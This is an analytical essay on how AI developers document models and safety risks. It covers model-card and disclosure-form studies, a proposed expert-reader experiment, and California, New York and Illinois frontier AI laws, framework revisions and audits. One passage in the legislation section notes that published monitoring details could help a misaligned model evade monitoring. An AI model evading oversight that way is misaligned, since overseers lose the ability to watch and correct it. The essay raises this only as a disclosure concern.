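These experiments could lead an AI developer worried about its reputation to be precise about safeguards and vague about what the model could help an attacker do. Many readers of system cards already know something about the risk, as Arikan's article group did, so candid detail might affect them strongly. The later loss of credibility is a reason to be candid, but it came only after the risk had materialized. If a disaster is unlikely, the developer will probably never lose credibility for being vague.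 Policymakers might respond differently from investors, since a regulator who finds an alarming result may be grateful to the developer that published it.

### A tool that prompts writers

Two earlier studies looked at how people document AI models, mostly ones much smaller than today's leading models. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) examined 132 model documents from companies, the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They first tried to rate how well each document covered a subject, but their raters disagreed too often, so they used 22 yes/no questions about whether information was present. They accepted that the answers would not measure whether the information was complete or accurate.

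Fewer than half of the documents contained 18 of the 22 kinds of information. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% gave a concrete measurement to support the discussion. Much of the information present was vague. One criterion was whether a document described the model's intended inputs. A document that called its model a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" implied Dutch text but didn't specify whether this meant news, reviews or social media. By contrast, Nvidia's document for a model that detects people and bags gave the exact image size and warned of trouble with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels.

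Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the recommended sections of a model card beside the code, with short explanations and links to good examples. DocML flags any empty sections before the writer exports the card.

Sixteen data scientists were randomly split into eight who used DocML and eight who worked without it. Each received a notebook and a poor model card containing three planted inconsistencies with the code. In two tasks of about 20 minutes each, they chose and documented a model, then built a new one and updated the card.

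| Outcome | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Planted inconsistencies corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The additions about ethics had some substance. One writer named the sensitive features that the model used and discussed its effect on two groups of people. But the result could easily be luck. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics anyway, the chance of all three landing in the DocML group is

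$$\frac{8}{16}\times\frac{7}{15}\times\frac{6}{14}=10\%.$$

The tool helped people find the relevant code but didn't help them correct more mistakes. Bhat and colleagues caution that a laboratory is a poor place to test such prompts, because the researchers had just reminded everyone, including the comparison group, what a model card should contain.

Like a presence indicator, the software's warning about empty sections checks only whether a section has been filled in. A tool designed to collect numbers would have to prompt for them, for example with separate boxes for the number of test questions and the score.

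### Detailed cards and downloads

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face from October 2022. A keyword search found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%. Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools appear to have generated 542 of those sections from a template. The template gave readers a section that most developers would otherwise have left out, but its presence reveals little about whether the developer had considered the subject.

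The same study tested whether better cards affect model downloads. A Hugging Face employee who co-authored the study wrote cards averaging about 600 words for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

| Batch | Models given new cards | Change in their downloads | 95% interval |
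|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads of the comparison models rose 2.4% in the first batch and did not change significantly in the second. The new cards therefore appeared to have a large effect on the smaller batch but had no visible effect on the larger one.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because they uploaded the second batch only a week later, so its three-week follow-up also included the holiday. The follow-up for the comparison models included it too. With so few models, chance explains the difference between the batches at least as well.

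Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that readers were better informed. Suppose that 100 people look at a model that suits 60 of them but not the other 40. The figures below are invented.

| Card | Suited people who download | Unsuited people who download | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Attractive but uninformative | 39 | 26 | 65 |
| Informative | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The attractive card raises downloads by 30%, but 40% of the people who download the model still can't use it for their task. The informative card doesn't change the number of downloads, but it helps people make much better choices. A candid limitations section could even reduce downloads. To measure informativeness, researchers would have to check whether people chose a suitable model or predicted its weaknesses correctly.

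### A form for declaring AI use

In a more recent study, *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) tested whether a form called DAISY improves the statements in which academics declare how they used AI in a paper. Each of 31 participants first wrote a statement about one of their own papers, then filled in the form, which generated a second statement that they could edit.

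The researchers scored each statement out of six, with one point per item. The average rose from 1.90 without the form to 4.42 with it, or 4.19 after the authors' edits. Everyone wrote unaided first and used the form second, so some of the improvement could come from having already thought about the task.

| Item | Unaided | Generated by DAISY |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the AI tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version | 19% | 42% |
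| Where in the paper the author used it | 16% | 81% |
| Purpose | 77% | 84% |
| Extent of use | 13% | 74% |
| Author takes responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% |

Participants first read a definition that listed every item except the extent of use, but most still left out the version, the location and the statement of responsibility. The instructions alone therefore achieved little, and a form with a separate question for each item could plausibly help.

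However, the score only counts whether a statement includes each item, so it can't show that the statements became more informative to the same degree. About a quarter of the improvement came from the line in which authors take responsibility, a line that would be true of almost any paper. The form also produced phrases such as "in some parts of the manuscript", which give only a rough idea of where the author used AI.

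A disclosure form can draw out useful information and also cast doubt on it, as one author's two statements show. Without the form, the author reported using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for grammar. In the edited DAISY statement, the author added that AI had rewritten some text and helped with several figures or tables, and changed the version to ChatGPT 5.2, the example printed in the form. The author may have corrected a mistake or copied the example. Ahmetoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their examples could have influenced the answers and propose comparing future statements with independent logs of AI use.

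### A test with readers of system cards

None of these experiments asked policymakers, auditors or other experts to judge frontier system cards with and without numbers. The closest precedent is a 2025 evaluation by Bogucka and colleagues, which Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe. Readers found information faster and performed tasks better with compact cards about an AI system's risks and benefits than with long narrative reports. That result is about the format of a disclosure and doesn't show how much its numbers help.

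Passages A and B from the first section could serve as patterns for a more direct test. Researchers would choose 12 real models that an independent laboratory had put through two similar biology tests. All 12 should have fallen below their developers' thresholds on the first test, so that boilerplate like passage A would be true of each. The results of the second test would range from weak to strong and remain secret until the end. Experts would read a short general description of each model, followed by one of four versions of its safety disclosure:

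| Version | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | No safety disclosure | To record what experts would guess anyway |
| A | Boilerplate | To test whether they learn anything from it |
| A with irrelevant detail | Boilerplate plus office names, dates and chip types, as long as B | To separate useful detail from length and specificity |
| B | First test's score and uncertainty, elicitation, expert baseline and threshold | To test the value of relevant detail |

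Each expert would see three models in each version, and the pairing of models with versions would vary between experts. For each model, they would estimate its score on the second test and give a range they were 80% sure contained it. They would not be asked about the first test because passage B includes that score.

If $\hat s_i$ is an expert's estimate for model $i$, $s_i$ is the true score and $m$ is the number of models, the main outcome would be

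$$\text{average error}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\hat s_i-s_i\right|.$$

Researchers should also report the bias, which is the same average without the absolute value. The example below uses two models whose true scores are 30% and 70%.

| Invented reader | Estimates | Average error (points) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the middle | 50%, 50% | 20 | 0 |
| Becomes alarmed by detail | 75%, 75% | 25 | +25 |
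| Learns from detail | 38%, 64% | 7 | +1 |

An experiment that measured only how worried readers felt could not separate the last two. In Arikan's design, pessimism was always justified, and including both weak and strong models solves that problem.

The number of experts need not be large. If $\delta$ is the smallest improvement worth detecting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across experts, of the difference between their average errors with A and B, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires about

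$$n=\frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

experts. With $\sigma=12$ points and $\delta=6$, this gives 32. If $\sigma$ were 18, it would give 71. Twelve models is still a small sample, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with others before generalizing.

If experts were no more accurate with passage A than with no passage, a presence score would be rewarding text that didn't inform them. If A also narrowed their ranges, it would be worse than no passage, because experts would be more confident without being more accurate. If irrelevant detail narrowed the ranges as much as B did, experts would be mistaking specificity for evidence. Some of the B passages should disclose weak elicitation, to test whether experts notice and raise their estimates.

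Readers of a real system card can take vague wording as a sign that the developer had something to hide or tested carelessly. In the experiment, vague wording would not be such a sign, because researchers would assign it. To measure the sign's value to readers, the researchers would need real cards from developers whose testing they had inspected.

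## Laws that require an item to appear

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to publish certain safety information. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accept comparable duties. A law that lists subjects to cover could work like presence indicators backed by fines. It could also require enough detail for readers to check a developer's claims.

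In the findings at the start of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California's legislators wrote that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The binding clauses, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, are less demanding.

### The operative words

SB 53 covers models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above \$500 million. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, a standing document about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, in one incident. Each developer must also publish a transparency report for each new model, and a system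 card can serve as one.

The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds". This requires slightly more than a mention, but a developer can describe how it defines thresholds without stating what they are. For example, it could write that a committee sets them after consulting experts and reviews them every year.

The transparency report must include "summaries" of the developer's risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. It adds that disclosures matching industry best practice are "encouraged, but not required".

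SB 53 is most specific about harmless items, such as the model's release date and the languages it supports. It also requires developers to give reasons when they materially change their framework or redact a published document. It does not require a sample size, a score or an account of elicitation.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says that this clause uses the same language as California's, but New York's adds "in detail". The state's attorney general could cite those words against a framework that spends one sentence on each subject. They apply only to the framework, and a New York transparency report still needs only "summaries".

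New York first passed a stricter version of its law, which required developers to keep records of their tests with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This adequacy criterion applied to stored records, not published documents. Legislators later replaced the whole text, and the new sections on transparency and reporting contain no such duty.

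Illinois's law uses the same verb as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A program could then collect every developer's summaries and count the subjects they cover, but the format would not make a vague summary more specific.

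| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | Would a general statement do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe how the developer "approaches" defining and assessing them | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" this | As in California, from 2028 | Probably, though less safely in New York |
| Evaluation results | "Summaries" | "Summaries" | "Summaries", machine-readable | Probably, if it states some result |
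| Elicitation | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | A developer can omit it |
| Outside testing | Describe the approach to using third parties, and summarize "the extent" of their involvement | The same, with the framework part "in detail" | As in California | Yes, if it says how far they were involved |

The EU's Code also requires a model report to describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including in work on other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes this rule and points out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what a developer should disclose about the models its own staff use.

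Their own list includes more exact items that a law could require, such as how long models usually work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A developer could answer "describe how you use the model" with a remark about helping engineers write code, but it would have much more trouble answering the other two questions that way.

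### True statements that tell readers nothing

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to \$1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish or submit "a compliant document", makes a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case. New York and Illinois penalize similar violations, with a maximum of \$3 million for each violation after the first.

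For a company that barely qualifies as large, a \$1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish a basic transparency report and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

Being uninformative is not one of the four violations, and the ban on misleading statements exempts statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Whether a vague sentence breaks the law therefore depends on what it hides. The cases below are invented, and the last column gives a plain reading of the text, though a court could decide otherwise.

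| Published statement | What happened | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts reviewed the results." | One expert spent a day on them and had no objections | Probably lawful |
| "Experts reviewed the results." | The expert said the test was worthless | Arguably misleading |
| "The model fell below our threshold." | It did, and the developer had set the threshold beforehand | Probably lawful |
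| "The model fell below our threshold." | The developer raised the threshold after seeing the score | Arguably misleading |
| "We assessed the model for catastrophic risk." | The report gives no results at all | Probably not a compliant document |

In the last case, the attorney general could argue that a report without results contains no summary of them. That argument is much weaker against a report with the sentence "the model fell below our threshold", because that is a result, though a very short one. Passage A from the first section would probably withstand a legal challenge if every sentence in it were true. If judges are as tolerant as those who ruled on companies' generic risk factors, developers may find general wording safer than precise wording.

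The penalty for the fourth violation, failing to follow one's own framework, makes promises that used to be voluntary legally binding. Because vague promises are hard to break, it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to remove the details that would make a framework informative.

### Interchangeable wording: an illustration

The following passage would probably meet SB 53's requirement on thresholds.

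> **Framework passage (constructed).** We define capability thresholds by consulting experts and studying how people could misuse our models. Before release, we assess each frontier model against these thresholds using a range of evaluations. We review the thresholds regularly.

Almost any developer could print it, and other companies could reuse some real wording nearly as easily. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI quotations below appear in *Silent Revision* (Louis Yiven Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers' frameworks change. The Anthropic entry paraphrases the policy discussed in the first section.

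| Developer | Wording | Could a rival print it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, earlier version | Progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, later version | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Yes |
| Anthropic | The company cannot yet give highly specific advance detail about which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold | Yes |
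| OpenAI, first version | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Yes, if the rival already gave such access |

This is only an illustration. Zhu picked the first, second and fourth passages as examples of wording that changed, so they can't show how common such language is or which company writes best.

The name-swapping test can mislead when applied to thresholds, because a threshold is a standard that two developers can sensibly share. Either of Google DeepMind's versions could appear under another company's name without readers noticing, yet the earlier one is much more useful. A better test is whether two readers with the same facts would agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

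Suppose a measure of AI progress rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, rose by 16 in 2025, and is now rising by 22 a year. Progress is now 2.2 times as fast as in 2020–2024, which exceeds the earlier version's example of 2x. Under the later version, a developer could use 2025 as the "historical" rate, report that progress is 1.4 times as fast, and argue that the increase isn't substantial.

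### Changes that a presence score misses

Google DeepMind's announcement of the new version said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. A presence indicator would also have missed the loss of the 2x figure, since both versions mention a threshold. Zhu set out to measure how often this happens. The study traced commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers, in these steps:

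1. Divide the old framework into commitments, such as a promise to run a certain kind of test.
2. Find each commitment in the new version and record whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Record any additions too.
3. Count a change as material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, consequences, or what the developer will disclose.
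4. Read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is "announced" if the account identifies it and its direction, "partially announced" if the account only points to the commitment or its general type, and "silent" if it does neither.

Four of the 12 revisions, all by xAI, came with no account at all, so the main results cover the other eight. Zhu calculates two rates:

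$$\text{strict}=\frac{\text{silent}+\text{partially announced}}{\text{all material changes}},\qquad \text{lenient}=\frac{\text{silent}}{\text{all material changes}}.$$

When OpenAI replaced the first version of its framework, for example, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is $24/42\approx57\%$. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is $10/42\approx24\%$.

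Across the eight revisions, the strict rate was 64% (95% interval 59% to 69%) and the lenient rate was 30%. The gap comes from changes that readers could only partly identify, such as when a company says it made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive" without listing which ones. Both rates were lower, at 49% and 20%, when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

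About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu considers this consistent with decoupling, because a company that cares about appearances would describe its additions more readily than its retreats. But changelog writers may simply be more interested in what is new, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

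OpenAI's revision weakened, removed or moved 30 of the 41 commitments in the earlier version. A scorer using SB 53's ten subjects as a checklist could have given both versions full marks. A coverage score might even rise if such a revision added a short passage on a new subject. A scorer would need the old version and several hours to compare the two to notice the weakening.

An important weakness of the study, which Zhu acknowledges, is that no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, although Anthropic's own framework was one of those studied. Two other Claude models coded a sample of changes as announced, partially announced or silent. Their agreement with the final codes was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were between "announced" and "partially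 announced", so the lenient rate is probably more reliable than the strict one. The measure also gives a slight narrowing of scope the same weight as the removal of a whole test.

All four sets of rules deal with revisions, but none requires a list of changes.

| Rules | What a developer must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois (from 2028) | After a material modification, the new framework and a justification | Publication within 30 days |
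| EU Code | The updated framework, with a changelog saying how and why it changed | To the EU's AI Office within five business days |

A company could satisfy either rule with a paragraph about its changing view of the risks. Zhu found no drop in silence after California's duty took effect. The strict rate of silence was 60% in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law.

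Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would also qualify. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions. For one of these, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's written explanations left out two. Anthropic did not publish one for its largest revision, which had 86 material changes.

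An important change can be hard to find in a redline with hundreds of corrected commas, and a list of changes can omit it. Requiring both would add little work, since software produces the redline and the developer already knows what it meant to change.

### How much detail a law should demand

California still has some room to decide how strict SB 53 will be. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that the state faces early in implementation. In their account, the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and "disclose the evidence behind them", while government bodies verify the claims. (Since doing this work, one of the authors has joined the state office that receives developers' confidential risk summaries, and another has joined Anthropic.)

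The clauses require summaries, so the law will produce evidence only if someone insists on more detail. SB 53 does not expressly give any agency power to set a minimum level of detail. The Office of Emergency Services can write rules about which federal incident-reporting standards count as equivalent, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions. Pressure for detail would probably have to come from the attorney general's view of what makes a document "compliant", from informal guidance, or from a new law. The RAISE Act has a section on rulemaking authority, which might make it easier for New York to define "in detail".

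Legislators have good reasons to keep a statute general. The science is young, and a specific requirement could lock in a poor method. If a law in early 2025 had required scores on the single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, developers would have had to keep reporting scores from the format in which o3 and o1 tied. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report results on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of skills relevant to AI research, but note that the best models may already be approaching the maximum scores.

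Some details are also sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer published how much computing power its internal models use, rivals could learn about its strategy or an unreleased model, and might speed up their own internal research to keep pace. Details of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid the monitoring.

The first objection is strong against a law that names particular tests. It is much weaker against one that requires basic facts about whichever tests the developer chose. A duty to state the number of questions would have applied equally well to both versions of the virology test. For example, a legislature could write:

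> **Disclosure clause (constructed).** For each evaluation it relies on, a developer shall state the number of tasks, the result and its uncertainty, the tools and resources available to the model, and the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. It may withhold any of these if it gives a specific reason.

This would leave developers free to improve their tests every month. They could still choose weak tests or use the exception to give stock excuses, like Anthropic's repeated refusal in the transparency index, but readers could see which facts were missing.

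To protect sensitive information, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish high-level summaries and give the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders. The public summaries risk becoming boilerplate. One of their examples of a safe summary is that a developer uses internal models "for coding assistance, to generate synthetic data", which would be true of many AI companies. They also suggest publishing proportions, which is better. A developer that reports that human experts review 60% of changes to its training process reveals little to a rival, and readers can check whether the figure falls the following year.

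Regulators may not get much detail either. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer could send the same general paragraph each time, and only officials would see it, because the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Outside indexes therefore can't score them.

### What Illinois's auditors would check

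The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the others by requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Lawyers describe the audit's scope in different ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it an audit of compliance. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says auditors will be "examining model risks and mitigations". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification.

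The act's wording fits the first description better. It requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Some of those requirements concern only form. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a framework covers ten subjects and that a developer published a justification within 30 days of changing the framework.

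The same section also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the audit can only be as demanding as the framework. In an invented example, one company promises to "assess biological risk using appropriate methods" and another promises that two teams will each spend 100 hours trying to bring out a model's full ability before release. The first company's auditor has to confirm little more than that an assessment took place, while the second's can read the logs and count the hours. If the second company later adopts the first company's wording, its next audit becomes easier to pass. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

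The same section bans false and misleading statements, which gives auditors a better way to examine substance. To decide whether "the model does not pose a significant biological risk" is misleading, an auditor would have to look at the tests behind it. The act allows this by giving auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. It also requires them to have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. However, an auditor who preferred a narrow job could accept that the developer acted in good faith and look no further.

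The auditor must also give "a detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. This could expose decoupling, for instance if the staff who run safety tests have no influence over launch dates. But the act does not require the auditor to judge whether a threshold is low enough or whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and receive a clean report.

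The law makes the audit more informative than many existing statements by outside reviewers. The report must name the people involved, explain the method, describe the information they saw and disclose conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The public gets a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report.

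The audit had broad political support, and the House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the audit's content after hearing concerns from Anthropic, the group Secure AI and others. The legislators did not say how much testing evidence an auditor must examine before deciding that a statement about risk is not misleading, so the first auditors will largely decide that themselves.
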